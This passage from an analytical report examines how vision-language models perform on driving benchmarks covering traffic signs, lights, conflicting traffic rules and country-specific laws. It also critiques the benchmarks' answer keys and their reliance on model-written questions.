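More than 25 of the 220 sign models forbid stopping, standing or parking in some form. They include "No Standing Any Time", "No Parking Except Trucks", "No Stopping Weekdays" and "No Standing Except Farmers Market". The legal differences between them are narrow. In New York, a driver may stop briefly at a "No Parking" sign to unload goods, may stop at a "No Standing" sign only to pick up or drop off passengers, and may do neither at a "No Stopping" sign. An AI model that recognizes only that the driver shouldn't leave the car there will often choose the wrong sign.

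**Hours and small text.** Posted hours seem to make signs harder for models. After fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5 scored lowest, at 38.94%, on a plate that reads "7:30 AM - 8:30 AM, 2:30 PM - 3:30 PM". A "Weekday Only" sign is also among the ten hardest. The effect of extra wording is less clear. The fine-tuned VILA-1.5 scored above 90% on "No Parking" and below 70% on "No Parking Any Time", but LLaVA-1.5 did about equally well on both.

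Some signs have an arrow that shows on which side of the pole the ban applies. The fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 seems to have handled arrows well, scoring 90% on "No Stopping Any Time Left". But that may only be because the wrong options didn't include the same sign with an arrow to the right.

These questions test only whether a model can name the sign. A driver wants to know whether this car may stop at this spot now, as in the demonstration of Gemini in a Volvo. A high score on naming signs is necessary for answering that but not enough, because the model must also combine the sign with the time, the day, the type of vehicle and often a second sign on the same pole.

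### Similar options and real streets

Wei and colleagues repeated the sign test with distractors from the same family as the correct sign, so the distractors for a warning sign were all other warning signs. If the correct answer was a number, so were all the distractors. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.10% to 79.40%, so its error rate more than tripled.

The harder version is more relevant to driving, where similar signs are the ones likely to be confused. One of GPT-4o's published errors was to mistake a sign that ends a 70 mph minimum speed for one that imposes it. The two signs look alike, and a model that recognises the type of sign but misses the detail will get the legal meaning backwards.

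Simulated signs could be easier or harder to read than real ones, so Wei and colleagues also tested the models on 1,303 street photographs from Mapillary, a crowdsourced collection. The photographs show 166 types of sign in varied light, and some of the signs are partly hidden. GPT-4o scored 84.73%, about nine points lower than in the simulator, a gap too large to be chance.

The open models scored between 34% and 57% on the photographs. LLaVA-1.5 rose from near chance in the simulator to 40.68%, possibly because real photographs resemble its training data more closely than CARLA's graphics do, or because the wrong options were easy to rule out. In one published example, the options are a speed limit of 70, a road bump, a crossroads with priority to the right, and the end of a speed limit zone. GPT-4o's 84.73% may therefore overstate its ability to read signs. A better test would combine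 real photographs with wrong options from the same family of signs as the correct answer, and GPT-4o would probably score lower on it.

### Traffic lights

To obey a traffic light, a driver has to read its colour and know which lane it applies to. A large junction can have a red arrow for the left-turn lane next to a green light for traffic going straight. Three benchmarks include questions about traffic lights in real street images, and they divide the task differently.

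Yu and colleagues tested the newest model of the three, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Each question has four options and comes with either video or images from eight cameras around the car. GPT-5.2 answered 82.0% of the traffic-signal questions correctly with images and 74.0% with video, while human experts got 96.6% and 95.4%. The video score probably comes from only about 50 questions, so the difference between GPT-5.2's two scores could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.2 and the experts is too large for chance to explain.

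The category combines lights, arrows and lane markings with their consequences for the car, so a wrong answer in this test doesn't show what went wrong. *DriveAction* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits the task into three kinds of question. Hao, Li and colleagues work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and used scenes that its test drivers recorded in 148 cities. The model receives three consecutive frames and a navigation instruction such as "turn left". The table shows the percentage of traffic-light questions that six of the twelve tested models answered correctly.

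| Model | Which lights are present and what they control | What the lights permit | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58.0 | 83.7 | 88.0 |
| Qwen-Max | 51.9 | 83.4 | 82.1 |
| o1 | 59.3 | 84.3 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.2 | 82.9 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.0 | 66.9 | 57.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.3 | 54.6 | 52.5 |

In the sample question, the model has to match lights to lanes by deciding whether a single round light controls all directions or whether separate lights control the left turn and the lane going straight. The scores in the first column therefore don't show that the models can't see traffic lights. The second column also includes true-or-false questions, on which random answers are right half the time, so its higher scores don't prove that the task is easier.

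Comparisons within a column are safer. In the last column, GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model, beat GPT-4.1 by 27 points on what the car should do, even though GPT-4.1 was the best of all twelve models at identifying the lights. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 tends to choose waiting even when the light for the car's direction is green. In several examples, it chose correctly once they added a written description of the lights.

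The reference answers come from what human drivers did, after the researchers removed illegal and unreasonable behaviour. If most of those drivers were moving through the junction, a model that tends to go would score higher than one that tends to stop, even if neither could read the light. This could explain GPT-4o mini's 88.0%, though Hao and colleagues did not test this explanation. An accuracy score also counts waiting at a green light and driving through a red one as equal mistakes, although waiting is much less serious. Anyone planning to rely on such a model in a car would want to know how often it chose to go on red.

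*Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving*, by Li, Tian and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence that models find it harder to match lights and signs to lanes than to recognise them. Its benchmark, VLADBench, contains about 12,000 questions built from twelve public driving datasets. In one group of tasks, models identify the type, status or meaning of lights, signs and road markings. GPT-4o scored 69.09 on these, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open model, scored 70.76. In another group, models must work out which light or sign belongs to which lane and how signs relate to one another. Their scores there were 49.56 and 47.88, and most of the other models scored below 40.

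These scores include up to 20 points for answering in the required format. Accuracy counts for 80 points in the reading tasks but only 50 in the matching tasks. If GPT-4o always followed the format, its reading score of 69.09 corresponds to an accuracy of about 61%. Because the two types of task are scored differently, the exact size of the gap between reading and matching is unreliable.

Two other results from Li and colleagues show more clearly that recognising signals well doesn't guarantee matching them to lanes well. When they added an accurate description of the lights and signs to the matching questions, so that the models no longer had to recognise them, scores rose by up to 37% but remained far below 60. A small model that other researchers had trained on driving questions ranked first on traffic lights, with 75.14, but scored only 26.19 on matching signals and lanes.

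VLADBench also has questions about right of way, and models score much higher on these than in DriveQA-V. GPT-4o scored 78.96, and an open model with 4 billion parameters scored 80.58. The questions cover priority between the car carrying the camera and other road users, not the full order in which several cars should go. The small model's ability to match GPT-4o suggests that many of the questions are easy.

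### A Vietnamese driving test

The best recent result on real exam questions with pictures comes from Vietnam. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) collected questions from seven subjects, including the national driving test, and kept only those that need the picture. The model receives the question, options and traffic scene together as an image of one page. Random guessing would score 33.24% on the driving questions.

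| Model | Driving questions correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.28 |
| GPT-5 | 75.20 |
| o3 | 74.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.21 |
| Average of ten open models | 44.52 |

All these percentages except the average are consistent with a test of 367 questions. If the test had that many questions, chance alone could explain the differences between GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, but not Gemini 3 Pro's 16-point lead. Gemini 3 Pro's score shows how much a result from 2024 can understate what models do now. Claude Opus 4.6 came out later than Gemini 3 Pro but scored 17 points lower, so a strong general model isn't automatically good at these questions.

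The models' errors are unlikely to come from poor Vietnamese. When Dang and colleagues had the models transcribe the text on a sample of pages from all subjects, the commercial models were almost perfect. Translating the questions into English lowered the average score by about 2.5 points, which the researchers attribute partly to Vietnamese terms, including some from traffic law, that have no exact English equivalent.

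More often, the models used the picture incorrectly. Dang and colleagues estimate that in about 42% of errors, the model chose an answer that seemed likely in advance even though the picture contradicted it. This figure covers all seven subjects, so the share for driving questions may differ.

### Plausible answers without the picture

The same habit can also produce correct answers. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, their questions without the images, and it got 39.7% right, compared with 25% for random guessing and 62.4% with the images. The wording of the options can't explain much of this, because simple tricks such as choosing the option that shares the most words with the question scored no better than 26%. More likely, the model chose answers that are usually true on the road.

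Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 correctly answered 73.1% of questions about which road markings were present, but 93.1% of questions about what the car should do. In one example, it failed to recognise the solid line beside the car but still correctly chose to stay in its lane. The other options were changing lanes to the left or right, or making a U-turn. Staying in lane is a good guess on most roads, but the model would probably also stay in its lane when the markings require it to move over.

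Yu and colleagues altered the images for 1,000 questions to add fog, rain, snow or darkness. Fog lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 7.7 points on ordinary scenes but did not lower it on dangerous ones. Three other models without special training lost between 1.7 and 3.1 points on dangerous scenes, also much less than on ordinary ones. Hazards are often close to the car, where fog hides little, so the models may still have seen them. But a model that barely uses the picture would produce the same result. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by swapping in a picture from a different scene, with a different correct answer, and checking whether the model's answer changes.

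## Questions in which several rules apply at once

Most of the questions described so far involve one rule, but drivers often have to follow several at once. For example, a green arrow lets a car turn right, but the car still has to wait if a pedestrian is on the crosswalk. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 70,000 multiple-choice questions that tests how well multimodal models combine rules. The models do worst when one rule requires an action that another forbids.

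### How DriveCombo combines rules

Ma and colleagues started with official driving manuals and traffic codes from the US, China, the UK, Japan and Australia. A language model helped them split each provision into rules that link one situation to one action. They write a rule as *r* = (*c*, *b*, *a*, *n*), where *c* is its content and the rest are labels:

- *b* is the type of cue. A static cue is a fixed condition, such as a sign, a road marking or fog. A dynamic cue is something that other road users are doing.
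- *a* is the action, such as overtaking, turning left or parking.
- *n* is the norm, which says whether the rule permits, requires or forbids the action.

They then paired rules from the same country that concern the same action. A language model removed pairs that could never apply at the same place and time, such as a sign that allows merging and one that prohibits it. The labels determine the level of each question:

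| Level | Rules in the scene |
|---|---|
| 1 | One rule |
| 2 | Two compatible rules, both with static cues |
| 3 | Two compatible rules, both with dynamic cues |
| 4 | Two compatible rules, one with a static cue and one with a dynamic cue |
| 5 | Two rules, one of which requires an action that the other forbids |

Two rules count as compatible even when one permits a turn and the other forbids it, because a driver who doesn't turn breaks neither. At level 5, every action the driver could take breaks one of the rules.

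Two speed limits conflict only when no speed satisfies both. Maximums of 70 and 30 km/h are compatible, since a driver can obey both by staying at or below 30. But a minimum of 110 km/h on an expressway and a maximum of 30 km/h in thick fog leave no legal speed, so this pair would go to level 5.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, wrote the questions. Ma and colleagues then recreated the scenes in the CARLA simulator and captured four frames of each scene from the front of the car.

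### Three questions worked through

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supplementary Material for DriveCombo*, print two example questions for each level, along with the rules behind them.

In a Level 1 question, a car travelling at 50 km/h on a two-lane road comes up behind a vehicle doing 20. The centre line is dashed and the opposite lane is empty. The options are to stay behind, overtake, stop, or change lane and wait. The rule permits overtaking in these conditions, so "overtake" is presumably the intended answer, but staying behind doesn't break the rule either.

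In a Level 4 example, a car is waiting to turn right and has a green right-turn arrow. Several vehicles are approaching from the left at about 40 km/h and going straight on. The arrow, a static cue, permits the turn. The approaching vehicles are a dynamic cue, and a second rule forbids a right turn that would get in their way. Waiting satisfies both rules, while "turn right", "inch forward" and "speed up to merge" all risk breaking the second. A correct answer has to account for both the arrow and the traffic, and treat the arrow only as permission to turn.

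In a Level 5 question, the navigation system directs a car to turn right at the next junction, but the car is in a straight-ahead lane and the right-turn lane is full of closely spaced cars. One rule requires a car turning right to move into that lane, and another forbids a lane change that forces other vehicles to make room. The options are to force a way in, merge quickly, speed up to cut in, or stay in the current lane. The first three are versions of the same lane change, so staying in lane is almost certainly the intended answer.

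On a real road, the car can easily resolve this conflict by going straight on and taking another route. It only has to be in the right-turn lane if it turns right, and no traffic law requires it to follow the navigation system.

### Scores at each level

Ma and colleagues tested 14 models without help. Random guessing would score 25%. The last column comes from a version of the test that replaces the pictures with a written description.

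| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 5, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 pro | 86.91 | 83.66 | 72.06 | 69.82 | 44.19 | 47.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.80 | 82.16 | 70.96 | 69.62 | 43.99 | 46.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.71 | 77.19 | 70.32 | 68.03 | 43.06 | 46.60 |
| GLM-4.5V 106B | 80.44 | 78.49 | 69.54 | 68.22 | 41.86 | 45.49 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 78.54 | 76.09 | 68.84 | 65.42 | 39.86 | 43.33 |
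| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.31 | 72.07 | 67.59 | 64.03 | 39.33 | 42.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.62 | 72.59 | 69.61 | 62.27 | 38.10 | 41.47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.94 | 67.39 | 65.55 | 63.10 | 37.42 | 41.15 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 72.46 | 66.63 | 63.78 | 55.39 | 35.03 | 38.78 |
| GPT-5 nano | 74.04 | 69.76 | 67.09 | 63.43 | 33.24 | 36.33 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.32 | 58.69 | 54.90 | 52.32 | 29.54 | 33.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.79 | 47.80 | 45.98 | 44.55 | 26.66 | 29.82 |
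| Llama 3.2 11B | 52.46 | 49.23 | 45.75 | 41.94 | 25.74 | 30.22 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 61.72 | 59.29 | 57.39 | 53.15 | 25.10 | 29.07 |

GPT-5 pro ranks first at every level, but its accuracy falls from 86.91% at level 1 to 44.19% at level 5. After a correction for guessing, the share of questions it answers reliably drops from 83% to 26%. Thirty human drivers scored over 98% on a sample of 100 questions from each level.

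Adding a second rule lowers GPT-5 pro's score by only 3 points when the cues are static. The score falls another 12 points when both cues depend on what other road users are doing.

Even a model with no special trouble combining rules should score somewhat lower when more rules apply, because each extra rule is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose that GPT-5 pro reliably applies a single rule 83% of the time and that its errors on different rules are independent. It would then apply two rules correctly about 68% of the time, and lucky guesses would raise its score to 76%. Its actual average over levels 2 to 4 is 75%, one point below this estimate. At level 5 it scores 32 points below the estimate, so conflicting rules seem to cause additional difficulty.

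Ma and colleagues also wrote questions with three, four and five rules. GPT-5 pro's scores were:

| Rules in the scene | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 83.66 | 72.06 | 69.82 | 44.19 |
| Three | 77.93 | 69.83 | 65.71 | 42.19 |
| Four | 68.67 | 64.93 | 58.25 | 37.25 |
| Five | 61.29 | 59.15 | 55.00 | 34.78 |

Accuracy drops by over 20 points for both GPT-5 pro and Qwen3-VL 32B only at level 2 with five rules, although the paper reports drops this large for both models with four or five rules. GPT-5 pro's other drops from two rules to five are between 9 and 15 points.

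The calculation above predicts a score of 54% with five rules, and GPT-5 pro averages 58% over levels 2 to 4. It may do slightly better than predicted because extra rules often support the same action. In the published five-rule example, a car approaches a highway exit in rain and fog. Four of the rules require or permit it to slow down, and the fifth requires it to obey the speed limit.

### Seeing the scene or reasoning about it

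Misreading the pictures explains little of the models' failure on level 5 questions, where rules conflict. Replacing the pictures with written descriptions raises their scores by only 3 to 5 points. The best text-only score, GPT-5 pro's 47.42%, is still about 50 points below the human result.

GPT-5 pro also has trouble with moving traffic, even when the traffic is described in text. Its score falls 9 points between levels 2 and 3 in the text version, compared with 12 in the picture version.

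The two versions compared here may not contain the same information. The published prompt for the picture version contains images, a question such as "What should the car do?", the options, and a statement that the image provides the scenario description. If this means the street scene alone, the right-turn question omits the fact that the car is supposed to turn right. If the description appears as text inside the image, the picture version is partly a reading test, and the small gap between the versions is less surprising.

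The text version can leave things out too. In one level 2 question about maximum speed, one rule sets a limit of 70 km/h for a certain type of road and the other sets 30 km/h in fog, but the written scene doesn't mention fog. A model given only this description has no reason to choose 30, so the text version may slightly understate how well models reason.

### The order of priority

When two rules conflict, DriveCombo's answer key follows a fixed order, from highest priority to lowest:

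1. Pedestrian safety
2. Making way for emergency vehicles
3. Commands from people directing traffic
4. Traffic lights
5. Traffic signs
6. Road markings
7. Right of way between road users
8. Defensive driving
9. Emergency exceptions

Ma and colleagues attribute this order to China's Road Traffic Safety Law and its implementing regulations, but they apply it to all five countries. Claude had the order when it wrote the questions, but the published test prompts don't include it, so the tested models had to work it out themselves.

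DriveCombo's ranking of a police officer's signal above a traffic light is uncontroversial, but its ranking of emergency vehicles is more doubtful. If an ambulance comes up behind a car waiting at a red light, DriveCombo ranks making way above obeying the light, so the car should move past the light. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to let an emergency vehicle pass while still complying with traffic signs, which in British law include traffic lights. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025), a paper on adapting cars to different countries' laws, summarises the British duty as giving way "when safe to do so". Keeping the car at the light would therefore be a legally defensible answer in Britain, but DriveCombo's answer key would count it as wrong.

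The order can also lead to two answers to the same question. In the other published level 5 example, a collision surrounded by cones blocks the car's lane, and a solid line separates that lane from the next. One rule forbids crossing the line, but another requires a lane change when an accident or temporary traffic control alters the permitted direction of travel. The car should cross if the cones count as a command from people directing traffic, which outranks the road marking. It should wait if the accident counts as an emergency exception, which ranks last.

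The right-turn example has a similar problem. The duty to use the right-turn lane presumably comes from a sign or road marking, and both rank above right of way between road users. A car that followed this ranking literally would push into the full lane, which can't be the intended answer.

Lawmakers often handle such cases by writing an exception into the rule. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes a system that stores the ban on crossing a solid line together with an exception for carefully passing a stalled vehicle. When Ma and colleagues split provisions into single-action rules, they may have separated some bans from their exceptions, which would create conflicts that don't exist in the law.

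Other researchers doubt that one ranking of the rules can fit every scene. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark with ranked rules, lets users change the ranking to suit the scenario. For an ambulance on duty, for example, making progress may rank above keeping to its side of the road. *ScenicRules* can also adjust the ranking to match people's judgements of example drives.

Even so, the order's Chinese origin probably explains little of the low level 5 scores. If it made the answer key wrong for other countries, models should do clearly better on the Chinese questions. The six commercial models averaged 42.41% on those, compared with 42.71% on the American questions and 41.29% on the British. They scored lower on the Australian (37.90%) and Japanese (37.26%) questions, but they also did worse on these two countries at level 1, where the order isn't used.

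The instructions for writing level 5 questions are a more likely source of disputed answers. They require a scene that doesn't fully meet the conditions of any single rule, so the test taker has to decide whether a rule applies. The correct answer must be "counterintuitive but reasonable" and should not always be the safest option. A model that tends to choose the cautious option would lose marks on such questions and could even score below chance, as Llama 3.2 did with 8.71% on level 5 questions with five rules. But the most cautious option appears to be correct in ten of the thirteen published examples, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

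### Questions that models wrote and checked

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a question, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 pro and Claude itself checked it. If any of them rejected it, Claude wrote a new one. Human experts then checked a random 5% of the approved questions. Ma and colleagues also tested the same three models on the benchmark.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, by Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), suggests that models can be biased towards themselves on tests they write. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote translation tests and scored the results, and each ranked itself first on average. The bias was smaller when the results were scored with an independent measure. DriveCombo is closer to independent scoring, because the tested models only choose a letter. Claude didn't come first on the questions it wrote. Favouritism would also raise the three models' scores, so it can't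 explain why they did so badly at level 5.

Wrong answers in the key are a bigger concern. The checkers had to confirm that the marked answer was correct and that no other option was. Yet in the text version of level 5, each of the three models chose an option other than the marked one more than half the time. When checking, the models could see the marked answer and its explanation, which probably made it easy to agree. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that the marked answer is the only defensible one.

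Several published examples contain mistakes that the checkers should have caught. One scene has a car in the "middle" lane of a two-lane road, and another has an oncoming vehicle on a one-way road. The prompt for writing level 1 questions includes a sample question about an approaching ambulance. The marked answer is B, maintaining speed, but the explanation gives A, pulling over, as correct. If Claude received the prompt in this form, it was given a wrong answer to imitate.

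The human result is the best evidence that the answer key is reliable. If people got 98 of 100 level 5 questions right, they would probably disagree with the key on fewer than 7% of such questions. But the 98% may be an average over all five levels, in which case the level 5 score could be as low as 90%. Both scores are far above GPT-5 pro's 44.19%, so a few bad questions can't explain the gap.

Ma and colleagues don't say which countries the drivers came from, or whether they saw the relevant rules or the order of priority. A driver who knows only one country's law would be unlikely to score 98% on rules from five countries without help, unless the questions need little local knowledge. If the drivers saw the rules, comparing them with unaided models is unfair. The models clearly disagree with human drivers about many of these scenes, but it is less certain that this is because they can't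 resolve legal conflicts. Researchers could test this by giving the models the order of priority and the text of both rules, then asking the level 5 questions again.

Fine-tuning on DriveCombo's training questions raised Qwen3-VL 8B's score to 60.2% at level 5, so the answer key follows some pattern that a model can learn. The pattern could be the order of priority or just Claude's habits as a question writer.

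### Similar tests and newer models

Language models also struggle with conflicting rules outside driving. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) took simple rules from sources such as contracts, government reports and how-to guides, then added exceptions, conflicts and constraints that nothing can override. In its introductory example, a shop refunds items within seven days, but not if the customer has opened them, unless they are defective. Each of the 96 test questions requires five such rules. The best of 11 models earned 53.83% of the available marks when the rules came from the same source and 50.27% when they came from different ones. The models often missed relevant rules or lost track of how one rule affected another.

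*RuleWeaver* uses only text, so its results support the view that poor vision isn't the main problem. But a model wrote its questions too, so those results don't settle the doubts about DriveCombo's answer key. Gong and colleagues also list reasoning under rules among the remaining weaknesses of the models they tested on transport questions.

*SafeDriveVLA* (Christensen and Chen, 2026) tests a driving conflict much like the one in the right-turn example, between a navigation instruction and what is safe in the scene. All the existing vision-language-action models tested did much worse when the two conflicted. The paper's own model first predicts how far to comply with the instruction, on a three-level scale, and then chooses an action. This reduced collisions under unsafe instructions to 38, from 60 for the best version of SimLingo, an earlier model.

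The newest models in the DriveCombo results date from 2025, so current models may do considerably better at level 5. If they do, researchers will need to check that the models can resolve conflicts between rules and haven't just learned this benchmark's order of priority.

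## The same scene under different countries' rules

DriveCombo's answer key applies one order of priority to five countries, but the rules themselves also differ between countries. In most of the US, a driver at a red light may turn right after a full stop if the way is clear. In Japan, the turn that doesn't cross oncoming traffic is a left turn, and the driver has to wait for a green light or a lit arrow to make it. The two junctions can look much alike, so a model that applies only one country's rules may break the law in another.

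*GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tested models on differences between countries' traffic rules, using 5,053 multiple-choice questions about real street scenes in six countries. The questions never name the country, so a model has to infer it from clues such as signs, number plates and vehicle types, then recall the local rule and apply it.

The table shows how the six countries differ on four points.

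| Country | Drives on the | Turn on red without crossing oncoming traffic | Stop sign | School warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Right | Usually legal after a full stop | Red octagon | Yellow-green, five-sided |
| China | Right | Usually legal | Red octagon | Yellow triangle |
| India | Left | Legal after giving way, unless a sign or signal forbids it | Red octagon | Red-bordered triangle |
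| Singapore | Left | Legal only where a sign allows it | Red octagon | Red-bordered triangle |
| UK | Left | Illegal without a green arrow | Red octagon | Red-bordered triangle |
| Japan | Left | Illegal without a lit arrow | Red triangle pointing down | Yellow diamond |

Road markings differ too. In the US, a yellow line down the middle of the road separates opposing traffic. In the UK that line is white, and yellow lines along the kerb restrict waiting.

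### Building GeoDrive-Bench

Ma, Xiao and Jiang listed 13 situations in which national rules, enforcement or road layouts differ, including roundabouts, bus lanes and turning on red. They also used Wikipedia and earlier research to compile a 20-section handbook for each country. Software then searched six public driving datasets for scenes that matched the 13 situations. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, picked the most relevant scenes and described each in a fixed format.

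From the descriptions and handbooks, the researchers generated about 17,000 questions of four types:

- **Perception** questions are about what the scene shows, such as signs and signals.
- **Prediction** questions are about what other road users will do.
- **Planning** questions are about what the car should do.
- **Region** questions are about a national rule or convention that need not be visible in the picture.

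The wrong options include answers that would be right in another country. To make sure the answer depends on the country, an AI model checked every question. It kept the scene and the wording, replaced the local rule with the matching rule from each of the other five countries in turn, and chose the correct option under each rule. A question stayed in the benchmark only if at least one swap changed the answer. For example, a question about turning on red in the US passes because the car would have to wait under Japan's rule, while a question about braking for a child in the road fails because the answer is the same everywhere. This filter and some basic quality checks left 5,873 questions.

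The filter's weakness is that one country with a different answer is enough for a question to pass. Five of the six countries use an octagonal stop sign, so a model that always assumes an octagon will be wrong only in Japan, even without identifying the country.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked the marked answers and rejected 643 of the 5,873 questions, or 11%. The most common fault, in 42% of the rejected questions, was a misread traffic light. People reviewed only a 10% sample and the doubtful cases, though Ma, Xiao and Jiang call the benchmark human-verified. The researchers repeatedly adjusted Claude's instructions to improve its agreement with human experts on the sample. Agreement on those same questions reached 91%, so some wrong answers probably remain in the benchmark.

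### Turning on red in countries that drive on the left

The benchmark's answer key depends on the rules behind it, and those rules contradict each other about turning left at a red light in India. According to the benchmark's list of situations, drivers must wait unless a sign or green arrow lets them turn, but according to its handbook, they may generally turn unless a sign or signal forbids it.

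The handbook is right. Kerala Police's *Circular No. 15/2018* (2018) reproduces India's national driving regulations, which let a vehicle turn left on red after giving way to traffic from its right and to pedestrians and cyclists crossing on its left. A later edition of the Ministry of Road Transport and Highways' *Motor Vehicles (Driving) Regulations, 2017* (2017) lists amendments up to January 2024, none of which changes this rule.

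If the answer marked correct came from the wrong entry, a model that knows Indian law would lose a point. Even the correct rule only permits turning on red, so a driver who waits is also obeying the law. The effect on scores is probably small, because most of the Indian questions are about pedestrians and overtaking. The Indian handbook also contradicts itself on speed limits near schools. One section gives a nationwide limit of 25 km/h past schools with warning signs, while another says India has no single figure.

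The entries for Singapore and Japan agree better with official guidance. The *Motorist Brochure* from LTA, Singapore's transport authority, tells drivers at a red light to wait until it turns green. The exception is what Singaporeans call "left turn on red", which the GeoDrive-Bench handbook says applies only at junctions with a sign for it. Language Councils' *Left Turn on Red*, an entry in a collection of Singaporean terms, describes it as a rule for T-junctions. A driver who followed India's rule in Singapore could receive 12 demerit points, which Singapore Traffic Police's *Basic Theory of Driving* (2026) lists as the penalty for disobeying a traffic light. For most drivers, 24 points within two years can lead to a 12-week suspension.

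In Japan, drivers must obey a red light even when they see nobody around, but they may go in the direction of a lit arrow, according to the Hokkaido Government's *Major road signs and lights in Japan*.

Ma, Xiao and Jiang illustrate their benchmark with a less careful comparison. They write that turning right on red is generally illegal in Japan, Singapore and the UK but legal in most conditions in China and the US. In the first three countries, which drive on the left, a right turn crosses oncoming traffic, so the equivalent manoeuvre is a left turn. The direction of the turn can change whether it is legal, as in India, where the exception for red lights covers left turns but not right turns. The benchmark's list of situations does use left turns for the countries that drive on the left.

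### Scores by country

Ma, Xiao and Jiang tested seven open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Their unaided scores ranged from 42.2% for LLaVA-1.6-7B to 61.0% for InternVL3-8B. Random guessing would score 25%. The table shows InternVL3-8B's accuracy.

| Type of question | China | US | UK | Japan | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 75.3 | 93.4 | 84.2 | 17.6 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
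| Prediction | 67.2 | 73.7 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 70.4 | 80.1 |
| Planning | 64.7 | 83.0 | 73.8 | 84.5 | 80.4 | 78.8 |
| Region | 48.6 | 39.0 | 33.8 | 27.1 | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| All questions | 63.7 | 71.6 | 64.7 | 39.4 | 64.4 | 71.4 |

The last row is calculated from the published percentages. They imply the number of questions behind each score, and those counts reproduce the model's overall score exactly.

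For each of the seven models, the standard deviation across countries (a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average) is between 8 and 12 points. InternVL3-8B has a standard deviation of 10.85, but its scores for its best and worst countries are 32 points apart. Almost all of this variation comes from Japan, and without Japan the standard deviation would be less than 4.

The models' low scores in Japan come mainly from perception questions. InternVL3-8B scored higher on planning there than in any other country, but got only 17.6% of the perception questions right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 97.0% on American perception questions and 16.4% on Japanese ones. The benchmark has about 495 Japanese perception questions, a tenth of its total, so bad luck can't explain scores this far below the 25% expected from guessing. The models must be systematically choosing wrong answers, as they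 would if they applied a rule that holds in most other countries. Many of the Japanese questions are about road signs, so a few unfamiliar signs could account for much of the gap.

Region questions were hard in every country. InternVL3-8B averaged 37.5% on them, which corresponds to reliably answering about 17%. But some of these questions have little to do with driving, such as what colour number plates private cars normally have, or which type of junction control is especially common in the country shown.

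Five of the seven models did worse with a step-by-step prompt, which told them to name the country, state the local rule, describe the scene and then answer. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 58.8% to 50.5%. Ma, Xiao and Jiang suggest that free-form reasoning reinforces wrong assumptions about the region when the model doesn't start with the right rule.

### Two signs

Japan's stop sign is a red triangle pointing down, with white Japanese text. Newer versions also have the word "stop" in English, as the Nippon.com article *Hit the Brakes* shows. Ma, Xiao and Jiang use this sign as an example of a cue that models often detect without connecting it to the local rule.

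One likely reason is that the "give way" sign in the UK, Singapore and India is also a triangle pointing down, though it is white with a red border. In the Singapore Traffic Police's handbook, "give way" means slowing down and stopping if necessary, while "stop" means stopping before the white line. If a planner relied on a model that confused the two signs, the car could roll past a Japanese stop sign whenever the crossing road looked empty, much as Tesla's cars did at all-way stops.

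The second example is a question about the sign that warns of a school or children ahead. The options are a red-bordered triangle, a yellow triangle, a yellow-green pentagon and a yellow diamond. The wording is the same for each country, so only the picture shows which answer is right.

Ma, Xiao and Jiang report that InternVL3-8B defaulted to the yellow diamond for all six countries, though it is correct only in Japan. The model did this even when it recognised the country from clues such as Indian auto-rickshaws and Chinese number plates. The default may come from American training data, since most US warning signs are yellow diamonds. But it is also wrong in the US, where the school sign has five sides.

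The American and Singaporean pictures don't contain a school sign, so the question tests recall of what the sign looks like. A model that answers wrongly might still recognise a real sign with children on it.

### Sorting the errors

To find out why models fail, Ma, Xiao and Jiang sorted about 500 wrong answers by hand. These came from InternVL3-8B and a version of it that they had trained further, and included the models' written reasoning. They used four categories:

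- The model misread the picture.
- It inferred the wrong country.
- It didn't know or apply the local rule.
- Its reasoning was faulty.

A missing local rule accounted for 84% of InternVL3-8B's sampled errors in Japan, 77% in India and 69% in China. It was also the largest error category for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Across the two models, its share ranged from 35% to 84% depending on the country.

These percentages are rough estimates. If the 500 errors were spread evenly over two models and six countries, each percentage would be based on about 40 answers, and the 84% would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

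Many errors also fit more than one category. In an example from China, the picture shows blue number plates with white characters. InternVL3-8B described them as white with black characters, said that this was the Chinese standard, and then chose "black plates with white/silver characters". It misread the picture, recalled the wrong rule and gave an answer that contradicted its reasoning. In an Indian example, the model correctly recalled that private cars have white plates with black characters, noted that one option didn't fit, and chose that option anyway. Ma, Xiao and Jiang present both as cases of the model using an incorrect or generic rule, but the Indian one looks more like faulty reasoning.

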